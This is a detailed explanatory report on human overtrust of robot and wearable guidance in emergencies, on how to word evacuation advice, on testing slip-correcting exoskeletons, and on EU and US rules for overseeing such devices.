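In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) used a guide robot in a staged building fire. Nobody wore the wheeled robot, but it gave the kind of advice that a wearable assistant would give.

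Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher steered a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each of 26 volunteers to a conference room. The robot took an efficient route with 13 of them and a roundabout one with the other 13. The volunteers did not know the study's real purpose. They shut the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, not to the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

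All 26 people followed the robot. With so few people, the true refusal rate could still be as high as one in nine overall, and one in five among those who have just seen the robot navigate badly.

The researchers then tried three variants on 16 more people. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* lists them as a broken robot, an immobilised robot and incorrect guidance. For several volunteers, the robot stopped before the alarm and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance variant, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room that had no visible exit and a door partly blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo Australia, two squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit.

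R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. Subtracting the groups already described shows that nine of the ten people in the other two variants followed the robot.

### Was it overtrust?

Overtrust means following a system further than its reliability justifies, and it is debatable whether the 26 did that. The smoke was in the hallway that led back to the marked door, so leaving by the back was sensible. No comparison group evacuated without a robot, so some of the 26 might have gone that way anyway. Entering the dark room is harder to justify, but only two people did so.

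The volunteers may also have doubted the danger. Wagner's slides report low scores for realism, although people became more confused. Anyone who guessed that the smoke was part of the study risked nothing by following the robot. The slides also report that few people noticed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot, so most people were not choosing the robot's advice over the sign.

They may instead have been deferring to the experimenters, who had asked them to follow the robot a few minutes earlier. Wagner describes a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues that avoids this problem because the students did not know they were in an experiment. A robot asked to be let through a secure door, and the students had recently received security warnings. When the robot had an excuse, 80% let it in. Of the 15 people who said afterwards that they had considered it might be carrying a bomb,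 13 had let it in. So people do comply with robots when no experimenter is asking them to, though holding a door is a much smaller commitment than choosing an escape route.

The label on the robot may also have mattered. The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure". People also defer to human authority. In *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment*, Vancetti, Lovreglio and colleagues (2025) had 131 people choose between two exits in a burning metro station. A member of staff or a firefighter pointed one way while up to 20 virtual passengers went the other. Both the pointing and the crowd affected people's choices, and the firefighter had more influence than the member of staff. Some of what looks like trust in machines may therefore be deference to whoever seems to be in charge. An assistant that the wearer bought herself would have less of this authority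 than one issued by her employer or the building's operator.

### Do later experiments agree?

In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with 112 people. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95% followed. This confirms that people readily follow a robot in a real building, but it isn't evidence of overtrust, because the robot was working and the exit was usable.

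People are much more wary in on-screen simulations. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, simulated an office fire online and gave people 30 seconds to get out. The robot's exit and a marked one were about equally far away. If the robot had guided them well beforehand, 71% followed it, compared with 24% if it had taken a roundabout route. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, describe a similar simulation with an animated crowd running to the other exit. After a robot had made mistakes, 12% of people followed it and 78% followed the crowd.

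| Experiment | Situation | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robinette and colleagues (2016), real building | Good guide beforehand | 13 of 13 |
| Same | Poor guide beforehand | 13 of 13 |
| Same | Robot points to a dark room | 2 of 6, and 2 more waited beside it |
| Nayyar and colleagues (2023), real building | Surprise alarm | 95% |
| Robinette and colleagues (2015), online | Good guide beforehand | 71% |
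| Same | Poor guide beforehand | 24% |
| Nayyar and colleagues (2020), online | Poor guide beforehand, crowd going the other way | 12% |

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that physical danger makes people trust a faulty robot more, perhaps because they hand over responsibility to it. The low realism scores count against this explanation, since people who doubted the fire was real had little to fear. They may instead have deferred to the experimenters or not noticed the sign, which would explain the gap just as well.

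Virtual reality studies of whether people follow a robot's advice have given mixed results. In *Red or Blue Door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual maze with an advisory drone, and so few took its advice that the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a test designed to rule out the possibility that people follow a robot only because they think they must. Volunteers first explore a virtual building freely and leave by any exit they like. In a second building a shooting starts, and the robot either gives bad advice or switches itself off so that researchers can see what people do without it. UC Merced's *How I AI* reports that in one study from the same laboratory, more than half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

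The original finding holds in real buildings, but not for every machine or setting. People seem to follow a robot most readily when it is physically present, nobody nearby is going another way and they have little other information. A wearer alone in a smoky corridor could easily be in that position.

### Advice on a worn display

Developers are already working on evacuation guidance for headsets and glasses. The DVXR Laboratory has tried it on XREAL One augmented-reality glasses, which draw digital images over the wearer's view. In *If I Can See You* (2026), a study of companion characters shown in such glasses, one participant feared following a character away from an exit "without questioning it".

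Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, measured how the display affects this kind of reliance. Thirty-two people wearing headsets had 20 seconds to decide which of four coffee machines in a two-floor building would serve them soonest. The answer depended on both distance and queue:

time = walking distance / (1 metre per second) + 15 seconds × people in the queue

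In the trials, a machine 40 m away with no queue was a better choice than one 10 m away with three people waiting. People saw the machines and queues either through the walls at their real positions or on a small flat map. An AI adviser highlighted one machine and was right five times out of eight.

With the map, people wrongly accepted an average of 0.72 of the three bad suggestions in each set of eight trials. With the see-through view they accepted 1.41, or nearly half. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main problem was over-reliance, but people using the see-through view also rejected more of the five good suggestions, an average of 1.63 compared with 0.84 for the map. The see-through view seems to have weakened their judgement overall, though they felt equally confident with both displays. Some machines looked close through a wall but were a long walk away, and an exit could mislead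 a wearer in the same way.

With the map, 22 of the 32 people made their own choice and then checked it against the suggestion. With the see-through view, people almost never pointed in the wrong direction afterwards, which was its one clear advantage. In a fire, it therefore makes sense to show the wearer a simple map while she is choosing and an arrow in her view once she has chosen.

### When questioning does harm

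Encouraging people to question advice has a cost, because they will reject some good advice too. Suppose there are two exits and only one is safe. Let r be the share of advice that is right, c the share of wrong advice that the wearer catches and f the share of right advice that she rejects:

chance of reaching the safe exit = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)c

If she always obeys, her chance is r. Questioning improves on that only if:

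r < c / (c + f)

People with the map caught about 76% of the bad suggestions and rejected about 17% of the good ones, so questioning would help only if the advice were right less than 82% of the time. With the see-through view, that limit drops to about 62%. These limits are only a rough guide, because the suggestions were about coffee machines rather than fire exits. But if a device were right 95% of the time, a wearer who questioned it with the map users' accuracy would have an 83% chance of reaching the safe exit, compared with 95% for one who always followed it.

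This is a serious argument for plain commands, but nobody knows beforehand how reliable a device will be in a particular fire, and official advice can be badly wrong. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, recalls that announcements at the World Trade Center in 2001 told people to return to their desks. The best answer is for the device to advise firmly when its evidence is good and make the uncertainty obvious when it isn't, so that the wearer knows when to question it.

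### How advice displaces judgement

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. Time pressure encourages it because checking takes time. To counter this, designers can keep the message short and give a reason that the wearer can check at a glance.

In Nayyar and colleagues' simulation, 22% of people followed the robot when its message was "would you like to follow me", and 44% did when the message also gave a reason, "because I know the closest exit". A 64-word explanation did no better than a 14-word one and delayed people's escape by 7.47 seconds. At 150 words a minute, speaking the extra 50 words would take 20 seconds.

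But these people complied without judging the advice. Robinette, Howard and Wagner also found that people accepted the reason "This exit is closer" without checking it, although the two exits were equally far away. A wearer in a hurry cannot measure distances, but she can look left to check for smoke. The reason should be something she can see, hear or feel for herself.

If the device shows only one exit, the wearer has nothing to compare the advice with. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that adding another exit is not enough unless she can easily compare the two. Both of their displays showed all four machines, but people judged well only when the machines were easy to compare. Two exits, each with its distance and the latest sign of smoke, are probably as much as anyone can take in.

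**Hidden uncertainty** makes a guess look like a fact, and a general disclaimer does little to correct this. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people identified enemies and civilians in a simulation with advice from a robot. The researchers warned them that the advice could be wrong, and it was in fact random. About two-thirds still changed their minds when the robot disagreed, according to UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024). *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of home healthcare robots, found that many people followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction, whether its communication was low or high in transparency. A specific warning, such as "kitchen stairs not checked", may work better because it gives the wearer something to act on, but these experiments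 did not test one.

**Loss of practice** is the least studied of these effects. Someone who always follows an arrow may never learn where the stairs are, but this would take months to show, and the building experiments each lasted only one visit. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* is mildly reassuring. Over three weeks in a Tokyo museum, six blind people kept deciding for themselves when to follow a guide robot and when to act alone, although they were not in an emergency. A simple precaution is to hold some fire drills with the device silent, so that wearers find the exits themselves, and others in which it is set to give one wrong instruction.

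UC Merced reports that people were more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. A worn assistant for emergencies should therefore have a plain voice and no face, to make its advice easier to question.

### After a false alarm or a mistake

People also ignore good advice. Georgia Tech notes that people often stay in a building when the fire alarm sounds, and Wagner's review mentions people still at their desks six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993. In the online fire, one bad route cut the share of people who followed the robot by two-thirds, even though its exit was good.

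A slip detector is likely to give frequent false alarms, so a wearable device has many more chances to lose its wearer's trust. Fire advice should have its own sound, so that a wearer who has learned to ignore the slip detector doesn't ignore the fire advice too. After a false fire alarm, the device should tell her what caused it and whether anyone has fixed the problem.

Admitting a fault immediately may not persuade people to follow advice again, even though it is honest. In the online fire simulation, the robot displayed an apology or a promise to do better, either straight after leading people along a bad route or later, when it asked them to follow it again. The early messages had no significant effect, but the late ones led people to follow the robot about as often as one that had made no mistake. The difference between early and late messages was significant for the promise (p = 0.003)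 but not for the apology (p = 0.089).

The late messages made people follow a robot that was no more reliable than before, so they don't show that a device should save its apologies for the emergency. In a fire, the device should admit a fault at once, whatever this does to the wearer's trust, because she may be walking the wrong way. It should give a new instruction with the admission, and promise better advice only if something has changed. It may also have to repeat the message, since about 29% of the people in the online study could not correctly identify what the robot had said. The researchers excluded these people from the results.

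### Wording for a smoke-filled corridor

A woman opens her office door and finds smoke in the corridor. The stairs by the lift are 15 m to her left, and the stairs by the kitchen are 35 m to her right. A building sensor has detected smoke by the lift, but the kitchen stairs have no sensor.

Such data may soon be easier to get. ANSI's *NIST Releases AI Model for Fire Evacuation* (2026) describes Safe Step, a model from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that uses electronic displays to direct people to safer exits. According to NIST, it would use live sensor data to adjust its advice as the fire develops.

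"Follow the arrow to the safest exit" is a poor message because it gives no reason or alternative, and it claims that the exit is the safest when nobody knows that. The table shows a better sequence, with speaking times calculated at 150 words a minute.

| When | Spoken words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At the office door | "Go right to the kitchen stairs. Smoke by the lift." | 4 s |
| As she walks | "Kitchen stairs not checked. Feel the door before opening it." | 4 s |
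| Just before the stairs | "If it's hot or smoky, return to room 12 and shut the door." | 5.2 s |
| Only if new data show smoke there | "Correction: smoke on the kitchen stairs. Return to room 12." | 4 s |

The action comes first, so she can start moving before the message ends. She can check the reason by looking left. Walking the 35 m at an ordinary pace takes 28 seconds, which leaves plenty of time for the next two messages. The stairs have names because "left" and "right" change when she turns round.

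She may have information that the device lacks. For example, she might reply that she came up the lift stairs a minute ago and they were clear. The device should then say how old its evidence is: "Smoke detected ten seconds ago." That is newer than her information, so she has a good reason to go right. If the reading were five minutes old, her evidence would be better, and the device should tell her so. If colleagues are running towards the lift, the device should repeat that there is smoke there, because it is hard not to follow a crowd.

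If the device has detected the alarm but not the fire's location, it should list the exits and leave the choice to the wearer, who can see the corridor. "Fire alarm. Location unknown. Two exits: lift stairs, kitchen stairs. Check for smoke" takes less than six seconds to say.

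## Testing the device and meeting legal requirements

A building manager can test spoken advice in a fire drill at little risk, but a corrective force can injure a volunteer. Engineers should therefore first test the device with nobody wearing it, then increase the risk in stages.

| Stage | What the testers do | What they find out |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | Strap the device to a dummy leg on a moving plate | How late the force arrives, and what happens when a part fails |
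| Harness | Make volunteers slip and trip, and also push them when nothing is wrong | Whether the device prevents falls, and whether it causes any |
| Conflict | Ask volunteers to resist the push or to make a different movement | How often wearers still do what they meant to do |
| Daily use | Let people wear it at home, at first with the motors disabled | How often it activates falsely, and with what result |

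In bench tests, testers should record the plate's movement, the trigger, the motor command and the force under the strap using the same clock. They should report the slowest pushes as well as the average. If 95 pushes out of 100 take 70 ms and the other five take 300 ms, the average is only 81.5 ms, but one push in 20 arrives after the body's own response. They should then repeat the measurements with a weak battery, a loose strap and an unplugged sensor.

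The conflict stage is the easiest to leave out. A tester might tell a volunteer to step left while the device pushes right, to kneel and tie a shoe, or to run forward and pick up a doll. This stage should also include trials in which the wearer must not move. Testers should report the share of trials in which people complete the movement they intended, and how much longer it takes them.

For the first weeks of daily use, the detector should run silently and record each moment when it would have triggered a push. The treadmill-trained detector that produced about 1,400 alarms a day would have failed this test without hurting anybody. If the silent weeks go well, testers can enable a weak push and later the full one. They should decide beforehand what would make them stop the trial, such as a single fall that the device caused.

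### Why the comparison must include wearing no device

Dooley, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *A passive leg-support exoskeleton adversely affects reactive balance*, tested the Chairless Chair, a frame with no motors that is worn behind the legs and locks at a chosen height so that a worker can sit anywhere. Six young adults stood on a still treadmill, counting backwards aloud, until the belt suddenly started moving. Each went through 28 simulated slips and trips without the frame, 28 with its seat set low and 28 with it set high. A recovery counted as failed if the safety harness took more than 30% of the person's weight.

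For a slip at 1.2 metres per second, the odds of failing were 2.85 times as high with the low seat as without the frame, and 11.78 times as high with the high seat. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these figures are not simple multiples of the risk. Suppose 10% of recoveries fail without the frame:

Odds without the frame: 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111

Low seat: 0.111 × 2.85 = 0.317, or a 24% chance of failing

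High seat: 0.111 × 11.78 = 1.31, or a 57% chance of failing

When people falling backwards tried to step, a rubber cap at the base of the frame often hit the ground and blocked the foot. After trips, the high seat made people lean 2.4° further forward and take steps 3.3 cm shorter. The paper's abstract also reports more failed recoveries after trips, but in the detailed results only belt speed affected the number of failures. The study tested only six people, who had just a few minutes' practice, but more practice would probably not stop the cap from hitting the ground.

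A trial that compares motors on with motors off cannot detect harm caused by wearing the frame, because the wearer carries it in both conditions. Suppose recovery attempts fail 10% of the time without a device, 24% with the device idle and 15% with it active. Switching on the motors cuts failures by more than a third, but the wearer would still be safer without the device.

### Why balance measures can disagree

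Many trials judge balance from posture instead of counting falls. *Development and Evaluation of BenchBalance* (Bayón, Delgado-Oleas and colleagues, 2021) explains that pushing people until they fail is not a safe way to score a device. In the BenchBalance system, an experimenter gives moderate pushes with a handheld 1.2 kg pusher that measures its force and angle. The person being tested wears a vest with 30 pressure sensors that locate each push.

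The protocol has 16 conditions, which combine eight places on the upper body with two push strengths, about 8% and 16% of the combined weight of person and device. The software rejects any push that is too long, too strong or in the wrong place, and the experimenter continues until each condition has five accepted pushes. The software then calculates how far the body swayed and how long it took to settle.

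One woman was pushed both with and without an exoskeleton whose motors were off. She generally swayed further and took longer to recover while wearing it. But when the push came from behind, the measured sway was smaller than the bending of her trunk suggested. Bayón and colleagues give two possible reasons: the exoskeleton's mass was behind her, and she bent her knees.

The first reason follows from the way the system combines the two masses:

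combined position = (person's position × person's mass + device's position × device's mass) / total mass

Suppose a 60 kg woman is wearing a 12 kg device. Her centre of mass moves 6 cm ahead of her ankles while the device's is 10 cm behind them. Their combined centre of mass is (60 × 6 − 12 × 10) / 72, or 3.3 cm, ahead of her ankles. Measured this way, she appears to have swayed little more than half as far as her own body has.

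Using more measures helps, but somebody then has to decide how much each one counts. *A Personalized Dynamic Balance Evaluation Paradigm for Hip Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking*, the September 2026 study with 46 torque settings, combined seven. They cover the margin of stability, how far and how sharply the centre of mass moves, and how much the body rotates. The researchers put each on a common scale:

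score = ± (value in this trial − median without torque) / spread without torque

Each score is signed so that a higher score means a worse result. The spread is the range of the middle half of the trials without torque. If a person usually sinks 8 cm in a slip, with a spread of 2 cm, a trial in which she sinks 6 cm scores −1. The final figure is a weighted average of the seven scores, with separate weights for each person.

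When the researchers used only the measure that gave the most decisive ranking, the best setting was different for two of the three participants. The weights also varied, with vertical acceleration counting most for the first participant, the margin of stability for the second and vertical movement for the third.

These weights should be treated with some caution. The computer searched for weights that made a few settings stand out most clearly, with a penalty if the top setting did badly on individual measures, so a clear ranking is partly a product of the method. A plain average of the seven scores chose the same setting for all three people, but less decisively. When the researchers held back one repeat and used the rest to predict its ranking, the average correlation was a modest 0.25 to 0.44. The seven measures also do not include the number of falls.

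For a device meant to prevent falls, the main result should be how often people in the harness fail to recover their balance, with failure defined before the trial. Posture measurements can help explain this result. Testers should publish every measure they took, so that nobody can select only the favourable ones afterwards.

### How many clean trials are enough

Serious harm from a push should be rare, which makes it hard to rule out. The 3/n rule used earlier for false activations applies to injuries too. If each activation has a chance p of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record is the 95% upper bound:

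(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is about 1%. A device that hurts somebody in one activation out of 100 would pass such a test about one time in 20, and a device only slightly safer would pass more often. The table applies these bounds to a wearer who gets one push a day, as with the hypothetical detector described earlier.

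| Activations without harm | Highest plausible rate of harm | Harm to one wearer at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 35 times a year |
| 300 | 1% | Between three and four times a year |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Once every 2.7 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Once every 27 years |

Collecting the data for the last row would require about 82 people to wear the device for a full year. If one activation causes harm, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% after 300 trials. Testers must not dismiss that trial as bad luck and restart the count.

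The trials also have to be independent, and repeated trials on the same person are not. Dooley and colleagues' 504 trials came from six people. Suppose one wearer in ten has a weak knee that a certain push will injure. The chance that six volunteers include no such person is 0.9⁶, or 53%, however many trials each one completes. Testers need 29 volunteers to bring that chance below 5%. They should therefore apply the calculation to the number of people as well as the number of pushes. They also learn little about pushes on stairs from pushes on a level treadmill.

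### What to record after each activation

Evidence about rare harm will have to come mostly from daily use, so the device needs a good log. After each activation it should record:

- the time, the kind of place (stairs, kerb, level floor), the software version and the settings in force
- the sensor readings from ten seconds before to ten seconds after, and the value that crossed the threshold
- any description supplied by a large AI model, and how old it was
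- the torque the controller requested, the torque the motor delivered and the delay
- whether the wearer's muscles opposed the push, and for how long
- whether the wearer carried on, took an extra step, fell or switched the device off

On the evening of an activation, the device can prompt the wearer to report whether she needed the push and what she was trying to do. She cannot be sure whether she would have fallen without it, so an engineer should judge the sensor record before seeing her answer. She also needs a button to report slips the device missed, because a log of activations alone would make a detector that misses half of all slips look perfect.

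### European law in December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI without changing the article. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Using a device's logs to evaluate workers would probably fall under Annex III and the earlier date.

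AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by those laws, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must need an assessment by an outside body before sale. A slip detector that triggers a push easily meets the first condition, because the new definition of a safety component includes any component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The maker can't avoid this by calling the device a convenience, because the exemption for user assistance does not cover AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

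The second condition depends on the product. Motorised boots for healthy people are machinery, so they fall under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It requires outside assessment where a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A detector that keeps learning from its wearer fits that description, but it is less clear whether one that the maker trains and then freezes does. The boots with two fixed acceleration thresholds probably contain no AI in the legal sense, because engineers wrote the whole rule.

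Article 14 will not apply directly even to high-risk machinery. To avoid overlapping rules, the European Union moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay under the AI Act, although the Commission may limit duties that medical law already covers equally well.

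The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured wearer has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product, and the maker remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

When a product is meant to prevent damage, courts must also consider its failure to do so. The maker of a device sold to catch slips could therefore face a claim if the device does nothing, as well as if it pushes at the wrong time. This could tempt makers to make detectors too sensitive, since a missed fall is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than repeated annoying pushes. A court can also order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses, which is another reason to keep a complete log.

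### United States rules and the ISO standard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a regulatory category for powered exoskeletons that covers prescription devices for paralysed or weakened limbs. The rule creating it followed an application for an exoskeleton called ReWalk (Federal Register, 2015). These devices are in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and the FDA lists them as needing a premarket notification, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

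The rule lists falls and unintended movement among the risks. It requires bench tests under worst-case conditions, software checks, clinical testing on representative terrain, and training for the clinician, the user and a companion. Makers must test manual override controls "if present", so the rule does not require an override. It also sets no limit on latency or false activations.

A slip-catching device for healthy adults does not fit this definition. If its maker claims no medical purpose, it will probably be an ordinary consumer product, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve before sale. The same device advertised for older people with weak legs comes much closer to fitting the definition. The table compares three versions of a device.

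| Device | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Boots with fixed thresholds, for healthy adults | Machinery rules, probably no AI duties | Probably a consumer product |
| The same boots with a detector that keeps learning | Machinery rules, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Probably a consumer product |
| Exoskeleton with AI, for people with weakened legs | Medical device law, and probably the AI Act directly from 2 August 2028 | Class II prescription device |

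The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a safety standard for worn robots outside medicine, ISO 13482, as *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). A standard is not a law, but following one can help a maker show that a product is safe. ISO 13482 covers "physical assistant robots", which include wearable exoskeletons, according to *Robots and robotic devices*, a summary from the distributor iTeh Standards. The standard has clauses on incorrect autonomous decisions, force control and manual controls. A companion guide, described in iTeh Standards' *Robotics*, works through risk assessments for worn robots.

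ISO notes that when it published the standard, there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts. A maker therefore can't simply look up how hard a device may safely push a frail person. A replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, was still a final draft in mid-2026 and will not cover medical or industrial uses either.

### Can a person oversee the first 200 milliseconds?

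A wearer cannot press a stop button fast enough to prevent a slip correction. Even with her thumb already on the button, she could at best stop the last part of the motorised boots' push. A remote supervisor would react even later, so nobody can oversee the first 200 ms by watching the device and stepping in.

A longer push gives the wearer more time to stop it. With the 1.1-second push that worked best at the hip, she could press the stop button after about a fifth of a second, or after about half a second if she first has to judge whether the push is wrong. The button is therefore worth having, although it does not control how the push begins.

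Article 14 probably doesn't prohibit high-risk systems from acting faster than their overseers, although a strict reading would, and that would rule out slip correction altogether. The article ties oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system. Car airbags also inflate without the driver's approval, and few drivers would want to approve each inflation.

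Under the looser reading, a maker could describe any design decision as human oversight. To prevent this, specific people need real power over the device before and after it acts. Engineers set the torque limit and publish the tests that support it. The wearer chooses which corrections she accepts. A named reviewer reads the logs and can withdraw a setting or a software version without the sales department's approval.

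Reviewers also have to check the logs often enough to catch a faulty update early. If 1,000 people wear the device, each gets one push a day, and one push in 10,000 causes an injury, there is about one injury every ten days. If a faulty update raises the rate to one in 100, there are about ten injuries a day, so a reviewer who reads the logs weekly would find about 70 injured people.

If a faulty update goes to only 20 wearers at first, about one or two will be injured in the first week. There is a 24% chance that nobody is injured that week and the reviewer releases the update to everyone. Waiting 15 days, until the 20 wearers have had 300 pushes, cuts that chance to 5%, but about three injuries are expected in that time. It is better to run the new version silently beside the old one first, so that engineers can examine every disagreement between them before the new version pushes anybody.
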